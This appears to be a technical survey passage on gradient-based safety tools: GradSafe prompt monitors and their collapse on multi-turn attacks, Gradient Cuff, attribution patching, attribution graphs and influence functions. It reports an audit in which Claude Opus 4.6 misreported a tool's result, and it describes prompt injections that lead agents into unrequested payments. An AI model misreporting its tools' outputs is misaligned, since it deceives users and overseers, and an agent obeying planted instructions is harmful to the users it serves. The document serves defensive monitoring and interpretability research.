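The gap for a slice is the average similarity of the harmful prompts to the reference minus the average similarity of the harmless ones. Suppose that on one slice the harmful prompts have gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their average, (2, 2), is the reference, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to it. If the harmless prompts have gradients (−1, −1) and (1, −1), their similarities are −1 and 0, so the gap is 0.89 − (−0.5) = 1.39. GradSafe keeps slices with a gap above 1. Because no similarity can exceed 1, a slice passes only if the average similarity of the harmless prompts is negative.

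About 12 percent of the rows and 3.5 percent of the columns pass, roughly 200,000 slices in all. The references for these slices are the gradient signature. To score a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure", runs one forward and one backward pass and averages the similarities over the K slices it kept:

score = (1/K) Σ cos(g(i), r(i))

Xie and colleagues flagged prompts that scored above 0.25.

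The signature is much smaller than the full gradient but far larger than a probe. Each slice has at least 4,096 numbers, so the signature takes at least 1.6 GB at two bytes per number. A linear probe on the same model has 4,096 coefficients and a constant.

### The original results

Xie and colleagues measured detection quality by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is not comparable with AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful prompts in the test, about 0.07 for ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and 0.44 for XSTest.

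GradSafe scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, a text classifier that Meta fine-tuned from Llama-2 7B on about 10,000 prompts and responses, scored 0.635 and 0.889. At their standard thresholds on ToxicChat, both had a precision of about 75 percent, but GradSafe caught 67 percent of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard caught 40 percent. This is a strong result for a method that needs only four examples. GPT-4, prompted to judge each request, did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest. Xie and colleagues could not test GradSafe on GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients.

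Further experiments support the explanation that the signature reflects safety training. Replacing the chat model with the version of Llama-2 that had received no such training lowered the XSTest score from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above guessing. The reply also apparently has to involve the choice between complying and refusing, since "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", at 0.914, while the neutral "I" scored only 0.687.

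Selecting slices of the gradient also helped. Using the whole gradient as one long vector lowered the ToxicChat score from 0.755 to 0.633. The choice of harmful reference prompts had a moderate effect. Pairs drawn at random from a pool of ten averaged 0.911 on XSTest, with a standard deviation of 0.042, and all ten together scored 0.932. The choice of harmless prompts made almost no difference.

When labelled examples are available, a second version of GradSafe trains a logistic regression on the similarities, much as a probe is trained on activations. This raised the ToxicChat score to 0.816. With a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, this version performed about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

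### Conversations

All of these tests used single prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, including Minghong Fang, a co-author of the original method, tested GradSafe on conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several turns (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026). They used Llama 3.1 8B and left the scoring rule unchanged. They scored a sliding window of one or more user turns, ignored the model's answers, and took the highest window score as the conversation's score.

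The harmful examples were 537 conversations written by people. The team first used 183 synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the harmless examples. With a window of three turns, the AUROC was 0.98. The team then replaced the synthetic chats with 2,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection, chosen to match the harmful ones in length, and the AUROC fell to 0.76.

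The threshold that worked best on the synthetic chats flagged 8.7 percent of them but 90.9 percent of the real conversations. A service that used this threshold to block conversations would have blocked nearly all the legitimate ones.

Real conversations differed from the synthetic ones in two ways that contributed to this. They include role-play, emotional messages and discussion of subjects close to what safety policies restrict, which can produce gradients similar to those of harmful prompts. They were also longer than the synthetic chats, most of which had only two turns. Taking the maximum over more windows gives a harmless conversation more chances to score highly, just as taking it over more tokens does with a probe. A manual check also found jailbreak templates among the WildChat conversations, which the team left in as part of real traffic. Some of the false positives may therefore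 be attacks labelled harmless, although the team does not estimate how many.

Adding more of the conversation made detection worse on Llama. The table gives the results against real conversations, including those for a second kind of attack and a second model.

| Text in each window | AUROC, human-written attacks | Human-written attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate | AUROC, automated attacks | AUROC, human-written attacks on Qwen2.5-7B |
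|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user turn | 0.81 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two user turns | 0.79 | 42% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three user turns | 0.76 | 40% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user turns together | 0.74 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Checking one turn at a time worked best, but it caught only about half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10 percent. On a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, that would mean about 51 correct flags and 100,000 false alarms each day.

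Sheta and colleagues attribute the advantage of short windows to dilution. Each harmless turn in a window adds its own gradient, which moves the sum away from the stored direction. Short windows did better even in conversations of seven or more user turns, where windows of one or two turns reached an AUROC of 0.86 and the whole history reached 0.74. They also did better for every type of human-written attack with enough examples to judge. With one-turn windows, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for direct requests to 0.90 for the group labeled "injection" in the dataset, which had only 32 conversations.

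A program called Crescendo generated the automated attacks, and the team kept the 149 conversations that got harmful answers from the model. GradSafe did no better than chance on them with one-turn windows, and with longer windows it ranked them below ordinary conversations. The team attributes this partly to GradSafe scoring only the user's turns, while the harmful content is usually in the model's answers. Reversing the score would not help, because GradSafe would then miss the human-written attacks. Llama Guard 3 did even worse when it scored only the user's turns, with an AUROC of 0.14 for one-turn windows, but Meta designed it to check responses as well as prompts.

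The team built a new signature for Qwen2.5-7B by the same procedure, but no setting did much better than chance. The order also reversed, with the full history slightly ahead of the shorter windows, so dilution cannot explain the poor results on Qwen. The threshold from Llama flagged between 39 and 83 percent of harmless conversations on Qwen, depending on the window. Qwen2.5-7B is also a safety-trained chat model, so safety training alone does not guarantee a usable signature.

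The team tried three fixes on Llama, and none beat the plain three-turn window. Subtracting the score of the surrounding context lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. Removing the gradient directions typical of harmless conversations lowered it from 0.78 to 0.70 in a pilot with 240 conversations. In another pilot with 40 conversations, a signature built from multi-turn examples scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original.

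Thresholds for probes can fail in the same way when the harmless text changes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a mid-layer probe flagged 1.8 percent of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold but 26 percent of the harmless prompts in a benchmark. The jump for gradient signatures, from 8.7 to 90.9 percent, is much larger, but the two studies used different models and data, so they don't show that gradient signatures are inherently less stable than probes.

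A conversation with ten user turns needs ten backward passes, one per turn, whatever the window size. Longer windows make each pass process more text, so one-turn windows used the least compute. They were also the most accurate on Llama. A service could run each pass as the turn arrives, but to block a reply before it begins, it would have to make the user wait for the pass to finish.

### A gradient without a backward pass

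*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), another jailbreak detector, estimates a gradient without backpropagating. It defines the refusal loss as the probability that the model will not refuse a prompt. To estimate this loss, it samples ten replies and looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry". If the model refuses two of the ten, the estimate f is 0.8. The first step rejects any prompt for which f is below 0.5, meaning that more than half of the sampled replies are refusals.

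The second step measures how sharply f changes when the prompt changes slightly. A backward pass cannot compute this, because f depends on randomly sampled words and on a search for fixed phrases, and neither has a usable gradient. Instead, the software adds a small random vector to the input embedding of every token, samples ten more replies and repeats this with ten different vectors. With e for the original embeddings, u(i) for the random vectors and μ = 0.02, the estimate is

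g = Σ [f(e + μu(i)) − f(e)] / μ × u(i)

If a small shift raises the number of refusals from two in ten to six in ten, f falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the fraction is −20. Hu and colleagues found that f tends to change more steeply around harmful prompts than around harmless ones, so Gradient Cuff flags a prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. Gradient Cuff stores no reference direction, so it doesn't use a gradient signature in the sense that GradSafe does.

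Ordinary API users can't run the full method, because the second step alters the input embeddings and ordinary APIs accept only text. Hu and colleagues assume white-box access, but the calculation requires only a way to submit altered embeddings and sample the replies. An outsider could run the first step with only repeated queries, but that step is much weaker on its own.

| Monitor | Llama-2 7B: attacks refused | Llama-2 7B: harmless prompts refused | Vicuna 7B: attacks refused | Vicuna 7B: harmless prompts refused |
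|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

These figures are averages over six types of jailbreak, and they count the model's own refusals as well as the detector's. Vicuna refused about 23 percent of the attacks with no monitor at all, so the first step added only about 6 percentage points. The harmless test set had just 100 prompts, so the false positive rates are imprecise.

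The full procedure takes 110 queries per prompt. On Vicuna, it increased the average running time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and peak memory from 26 to 42 GB. Processing many queries together keeps the slowdown to about elevenfold, far less than 110-fold, but the procedure is still much slower than a single backward pass. Prompts that fail the first step need only ten queries, which took 2.3 times the normal running time on Llama-2.

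### Predicting false answers

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) applied gradient signatures to false statements. They gave questions to eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights and used a language model to label each answer as correct, incorrect or missing. They then paired each question with a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computed the gradients for one weight matrix in each feed-forward block. Averaging these gradients over the questions with the same label gave a reference for that label at each layer. A small neural network classifies a new question by how similar its gradients are to the references at each layer.

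Grad Detect predicts from the question whether the model will get it wrong. It does not use the model's written answer, so it cannot identify which sentences in a long reply are false. Across four sets of questions, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 71 to 78 percent accuracy on balanced data, where guessing would give 50 percent. It was more accurate at predicting whether the model would answer at all, at 94 to 99 percent.

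For a model with 3 billion weights on an A100, the method increased processing time from 45 to 92 milliseconds per question. The backward pass took 38 of the additional 47 milliseconds. Using only the last five layers cut the total to 68 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, which confirms that stopping the backward pass early can save time. The 45 milliseconds are for one forward pass, so the relative slowdown would be smaller for a service that then generates a long answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Kamat and colleagues say that processing 1,000 examples with a model of this size takes two to four hours on one A100, or 7 to 14 seconds each. The millisecond timings may therefore leave out much of the work that their full experiments required.

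### A second reply to reduce false alarms

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) modifies GradSafe to reduce false alarms. Its detector computes one score with the reply "Sure" and another with "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. The detector uses ten harmful and ten harmless reference prompts. When it flags a prompt, the software starts the model's answer with words such as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue. This cannot guarantee that the rest of the answer will be harmless.

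On XSTest, false positives fell from 7.11 to 3.33 percent, while the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 95 to 91 percent. On ToxicChat, false positives rose from 1.55 to 2.54 percent, and the share caught rose from 66 to 73 percent. The abstract's claim of 52 percent fewer false positives therefore applies only to XSTest.

The published precision and recall also imply that these false positive figures are shares of all test prompts. As shares of the harmless prompts alone, the XSTest rates are 12.8 percent for GradSafe and 6.0 percent for the new method. Separate results for five models show higher false positive figures on ToxicChat, from 7.4 to 15.2 percent. Some errors are hard to excuse, such as both detectors flagging a user who asked how to get some scissors.

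Chiniya and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the thresholds, one based on the 20 reference prompts and one based on curves from ToxicChat and XSTest. If they used the curves, they tuned the detector on its test data, and a service would probably get worse results on new traffic.

The team found that the detector added 13 to 18 milliseconds to the delay before the first token, which was 80 to 101 milliseconds without it. That would be acceptable for most services, but it is surprisingly low, because two replies normally require two backward passes and the team ran models of 7 billion weights or more on V100 GPUs, which are older than the A100. Kamat and colleagues needed 38 milliseconds for a backward pass on a smaller model with an A100. A developer would need to measure the delay on its own system before relying on either figure. The team tested only single prompts, so the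 problems with conversations remain unresolved for this version.

### Gradient signatures compared with probes

A gradient signature has to detect more than a probe does to justify its backward pass. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared both kinds of detector on the same models and attacks. One of the activation methods, HSF, is a small neural classifier that uses the last few tokens' activations in the final layer. The other, HiddenDetect, measures how closely activations match a direction typical of refusals. These are the average AUROCs over ten types of jailbreak:

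| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 |
| HSF | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.808 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 |

GradSafe beat both activation methods on Llama-2, the model Xie and colleagues developed it for. On Llama-3 it tied with HSF, and on Mistral it did slightly worse than chance while both activation methods did well. These results are averages across attacks, and on Llama-2 alone GradSafe's AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.98 depending on the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran these detectors as baselines for their own new method, so they may not have tuned them as carefully as the original developers would.

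Grad Detect provides the other direct comparison, and its results favour gradients more consistently. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 across the eleven models, while a probe on the last layer's activations reached 0.69 to 0.77. But the probe was a weak baseline. Kamat and colleagues write that it outperformed every method based on the model's output, yet their table shows that it scored below the model's confidence (the highest probability the model gives to a token) for all eleven models. The probe also used only the last layer, while Grad Detect combined information from every layer.

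Gradient signatures have outperformed probes on the same model and data, but only probes limited to the final layer. Neither study included a probe like those Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, which use activations from a middle layer and a tested rule for combining tokens. GradSafe's clearest advantage is that it needs only four reference prompts, so it might suit a new type of harm for which a developer has almost no examples. Testing this would require comparing GradSafe with a good probe given the same few examples.

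## Tracing an output to its inputs and internal components

Gradient attribution starts from an output that needs explaining, whereas probes and gradient signatures score a prompt or an answer for risk. If an AI agent that handles a user's email sends $500 to a stranger, an investigator may have to search 40 messages, documents and tool results for the text that led to the payment. Gradient attribution can rank the tokens in them by how much each contributed.

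Tracing an output always ranks some tokens above others, even when nothing went wrong, such as when the user asked for the payment, so it does not detect harm. It covers only what the model computed from the given input, so finding the training examples behind a behaviour takes other methods.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The investigator first chooses a single number F that represents the output, such as the log-probability of the token "500". The simplest attribution multiplies each input by its gradient:

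attribution(i) = x(i) × ∂F/∂x(i)

To estimate how much a token contributed to an output, the software multiplies each entry of the token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that entry, then adds up the results. In a linear model, this gives each input's exact contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this a reasonable starting point for deep networks, but they show that gradients can miss an important input when the output has levelled off.

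If F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and it would be 0 if both inputs were 0. Because the inputs sum to 3, well above the maximum output of 1, a small change in either input has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are the attributions calculated from them, even though the inputs produced the whole output. A language model's probabilities level off in a similar way when it is almost certain of the next token.

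Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the input. For text, the baseline can be an all-zero embedding.

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

In the example, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) runs through the points (2α, α), where the sum is 3α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 1/3 and 0 after that, so each average is 1/3. The attributions are 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 and 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. They add up to 1, the full change in the output, as integrated gradients always do. Software can only sample the path, so the investigator can check its accuracy by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the output. With 20 evenly spaced samples, the example gives 0.70 and 0.35, which add up to 0.05 too much, so more samples would help.

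Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that each input takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For the 70-billion-weight example model and a 1,000-token prompt, these calculations use about 27 to 400 times the compute of serving the whole exchange. They would take between 36 seconds and 9 minutes on one A100 running at half its peak speed.

Integrated gradients can also disagree with other attribution methods. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, it assigns the entire output to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated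 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later proved uniqueness under four different sets of assumptions. These proofs give an investigator a mathematical reason to prefer integrated gradients only if the investigator accepts at least one of those sets.

### Attributions that ignore the model

An attribution can look convincing without depending on anything the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification. They replaced the trained weights with random values and recomputed the highlights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its highlights should look very different from the trained network's, but for some methods they barely changed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed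 the tests.

Plain gradients changed greatly in these tests, but gradient times input kept the bird's outline throughout (see the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Multiplying by the input copies the image's edges into the map, whatever the gradients are. A token with an unusually large embedding could get a high attribution for the same reason.

The problem persists in *FedXCrop* (2026), which applied the test to a crop disease classifier. Maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, still had a correlation of 0.81 with the original maps after the weights in the last two blocks of layers were randomized. The correlation fell to 0.32 or less only when earlier blocks were randomized too.

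These failures discredit particular methods, and an investigator can run the same test on the model at hand before trusting a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass and still be useless for the task. A more direct test is to delete the highest-ranked inputs and see whether the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an altered image may be unlike anything the network saw in training, which could itself change the output. This objection is weaker for an agent's transcript, because removing one email usually leaves an ordinary conversation.

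### Attribution patching

Researchers can find which internal components mattered by comparing two matched prompts, such as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and the same sentence with Seattle. In activation patching, they run the model on the first prompt but replace one component's activation with its value from the second. If the score for "Austin" drops sharply, that component carried information about Dallas. Each component needs a separate forward pass, and the example model has 5,120 attention heads to test (64 in each of 80 layers).

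Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If a is a component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂F/∂a

Attribution patching needs two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023). For a 1,000-token prompt, this takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, while testing each head separately takes up to 7.2 × 10¹⁷, about 1,700 times as many.

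The formula assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two activations, but the real response is often curved. Suppose an activation rises by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, so the estimated effect is 1. If the gradient falls by 0.3 for each unit of increase, the second-order correction is −0.3 × 2² / 2 = −0.6, and the effect is closer to 0.4.

Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies* and used the second-order term to correct them. The correction requires one more backward pass, or several if it divides the change into steps. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

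| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well for names on Llama but hardly helped with facts, and on Pythia a single step doubled the size of the errors. For models of this size, the one-step version took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task of 50 to 200 prompts. Integrated gradients, calculated separately for each head, would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

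Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so simple corrections at the component itself don't work. Corrections based on a neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested another possible cause, the normalisation steps between layers, and found that removing them did not improve accuracy.

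Attribution patching can also be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with the true effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model. In the other, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instruction, but the true effect was negative.

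A practical approach is to use attribution patching to shortlist components and then measure those exactly. The second-order term can also help identify bad estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the estimate and flag any ratio above 0.3; the ratio in the worked example is 0.6. On Pythia-410M, this caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flags were correct. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), so a few exact measurements can remove much of it. But the shortlist may miss a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

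### Attribution graphs

Knowing that an attention head mattered doesn't explain what it did. Attribution graphs use smaller units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which was developed at Anthropic. The first step is to train a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward steps from their input vectors, using only about a hundred active features per token. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

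To study a prompt, the software builds a replacement model in which the transcoder stands in for the feed-forward steps. It adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, and it fixes the attention scores at the values from the real run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output on that prompt, and each feature's direct effect on later features is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

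A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to it. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them is 2. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input.

In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe a graph of Google's Gemma 2 2B for the Dallas prompt. The graph shows "Texas" features leading to features that promote the word "Austin", as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model's one-word answer would look the same with or without the step through Texas.

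Building the graphs takes a lot of compute because each traced feature needs its own backward pass, which finds all the edges leading into that feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. On the example model with a 1,000-token prompt, 7,500 backward passes would take at most about two A100-hours. The actual figure would be lower because these passes skip the feed-forward steps. Training the transcoder takes additional compute, but a developer does this only once per model and can reuse the transcoder for every graph.

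Even after the software removes the less important parts of a graph, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, and that grouping related features by hand is laborious. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of that grouping.

### What the graphs leave out

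With a transcoder of 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61 percent of the influence on an output back to the prompt. The rest started at the error terms, which have no explanation. Progress on this measure has been modest. At the same number of active features, the new transcoder design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the traceable share from 57.7 to 61.7 percent.

The gaps can fall where a safety investigator needs an answer. In one case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with scrambled capital letters. The researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms. Such unusual text is common in jailbreaks, and transcoders reproduce it poorly because it differs so much from typical prompts.

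Fixing the attention scores hides another part of the computation. The model was asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and answered "B". In the graph, this answer led back to a feature marking B as the correct option, but the graph could not show how the model recognised 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Lindsey and colleagues note that a later extension includes attention.

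A replacement model can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew substantially over later layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for a short, tested link than for a long chain across the whole model.

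### A false report in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an attribution graph in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported what its tools returned, according to its *System Card* (2026). In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned the correct answer, 491. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors wanted to know whether the model had intended to deceive.

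The graph showed two competing influences on the answer. The tool's result promoted 492. The user's question had a stronger influence toward 491, which the model had already calculated while reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had used this earlier calculation and had not intended to deceive.

But deception features became active again just after the model wrote 491, and a tool that describes activations in words also pointed to deception. Anthropic concluded that the model did recognise afterwards that its report was misleading. The graph showed how one token arose, which the transcript alone could not, but it did not show whether the model was being honest. The case study covers a single episode and describes no experiment that changed the features to confirm the graph.

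### Tracing an agent's actions

Agents read web pages, emails and tool results, and an attacker can plant an instruction in any of them, which is called a prompt injection. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) used gradients to find the step in a transcript that led to an action. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, so the gradients came from three small open models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

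The investigator asks a question about an action, such as which step supplied an account number. The software writes an alternative action without that detail and asks a small model to choose between the two. The score J is the model's preference for the real action, averaged over both orders of the options. A backward pass then gives each history token i, with embedding e(i), a sensitivity:

sensitivity(i) = sum of the absolute entries of ∂J/∂e(i)

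The software gives more weight to tokens related to the question and combines the token scores for each step. If the three models rank different steps first, a fourth small model selects one of their leading candidates. The team compared this system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered the same questions by reading the transcript.

| What the question asks for | Questions | Gradient system correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct |
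|---|---|---|---|
| Source of unsafe behaviour, such as an injection | 249 | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Policy behind an action | 269 | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a failure | 257 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of a detail, such as a postcode | 266 | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| All questions | 1,041 | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The gradient system did better overall and took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 14.1 for Sonnet. But it made 13 mistakes on unsafe behaviour, while Sonnet made 3. An investigator looking for an injection would do better to start with a model that reads the text.

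The study also tested whether a small model must behave like the agent for its gradients to be useful. In separate transcripts where the agent was an open model, gradients from some small models that seldom reproduced the agent's actions still identified sources better than the agent's own gradients did. The gradients therefore seem to pick out text relevant to an action, which helps an investigator but reveals little about how the agent computed that action. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that their traces do not establish causes inside the agent.

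Other tracing methods need no backward pass. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention scores to find injected instructions. *AgentTracer* (2026) compares an agent's intentions with what it executed. It located the injection in 94 percent of its own test cases, 24 percentage points more than OpenAI's Codex agent did when asked directly.

### Audits, investigations and live use

Gradient attribution is best suited to audits, where researchers can choose matched prompts, wait hours for a result and confirm it with an experiment. Attribution patching takes little enough compute to screen a whole model. Attribution graphs are worth the effort for a few important outputs, particularly when the text doesn't show whether a model made a mistake or misled its user.

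An incident investigator can first use a text-based tracer to suggest which passage led to the harmful action, then delete that passage and rerun the agent several times. If the action stops, that is stronger evidence than an attribution score, and the test needs no gradients. Gradients save less computation here than they do inside a model, because a transcript has far fewer steps than a model has components. Testing every step by deletion took Liu and colleagues about 41 forward passes and 10 to 13 seconds per question, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for one small model's gradients. To explain why the passage had its effect, the developer has to replay the transcript through the same version of the model, so it must have kept those weights.

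Integrated gradients and attribution graphs are far too slow for live use. A small model's gradients could be ready before an agent completes a payment, but they would rank some source highest for every payment, legitimate or not, so the monitor would still need a rule for which sources an action may depend on. *AttriGuard* (2026) supplies such a rule for prompt injections. Before a tool call runs, it determines whether the user's instruction or untrusted content is driving the call.

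## Estimating which training data caused a behaviour

If an agent makes a payment after reading a planted email, deleting the email and rerunning the agent can show whether the email led to the payment. But the agent's tendency to obey instructions in emails depends on what it learned in training. Influence estimates help trace that tendency to training data by predicting how a behaviour would change if one training example were given more weight or removed.

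The direct way to find out whether a training example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that example. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers use an approximation from statistics called an influence function.

### The formula and a small example

Let θ be the model's weights, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and L(θ) the average loss over all n examples. Training adjusts θ to minimise L(θ). The investigator chooses a number φ(θ) that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply. Suppose training instead minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ), where a small positive ε makes z count slightly more. The influence of z is the rate at which φ changes as ε increases from zero.

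At the original minimum, the gradient of L is zero. At the new one, the gradient of L + εℓ(z) is zero. If the weights move by a small amount Δθ between the two, the gradient of L changes by about HΔθ. Here H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how the gradient for each weight changes when any other weight changes. So HΔθ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0, which gives

Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour and dividing by ε gives the influence:

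influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Extra training on an example z pushes the weights in the direction −∇ℓ(z), the negative of the training-example gradient. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ shrinks that push in directions where the rest of the training data strongly constrains the weights. The behaviour gradient ∇φ converts the remaining movement into a change in behaviour. Some papers drop the minus sign because they report the effect of removing an example.

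For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and three training examples with targets 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each is ½(θ − target)², so training gives their average, θ = 3, and the curvature is 1. The behaviour of interest is θ itself. The third example has gradient 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence is 3. Removing it means setting ε to −1/3, which gives a predicted change of −1. Retraining on the other two gives θ = 1.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate is too small because the method assumes the removed example is a small part of the data, and here it is a third. With 1,000 examples, the error would be about 0.1 percent.

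With more than one weight, curvature can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the behaviour gradient is (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. An example with gradient (−4, 0) has an influence of 4/10 = 0.4, and one with gradient (0, −2) has an influence of 2/1 = 2. Without the curvature, the scores would be 4 and 2, and the first example would wrongly rank higher.

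### Approximations for large models

For the 70-billion-weight example model, H has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Storing the gradients is also a problem, because each one takes up 140 GB and those for a million examples would take up 140 petabytes.

K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and replaces its curvature matrix with two much smaller ones, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients of its outputs. For a layer with an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, this reduces the number of entries from 4.5 × 10¹⁵ to 134 million. EK-FAC refines the result with another pass over the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. According to Anthropic, earlier work had stopped at hundreds of millions, and the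 larger models generalised in more abstract ways. The study covered only pretrained models, so it could not explain why a finished chat assistant gave a particular answer.

Random projections make the gradients smaller while roughly preserving the similarities between them. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients further in *LoRIF* by storing a low-rank approximation, and test the method on models with up to 70 billion weights and up to 3.8 million training examples. Other methods drop the curvature and compare gradients directly.

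Each approximation loses accuracy. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library for influence estimates in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, predicted the effects of changing its training data and checked the predictions against 400 retrained models.

| Method | How it works | Intermediate checkpoints needed | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
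| MAGIC | Backpropagates through the entire training run | Yes | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | Yes | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses factored curvature at the final weights | No | 0.26 |
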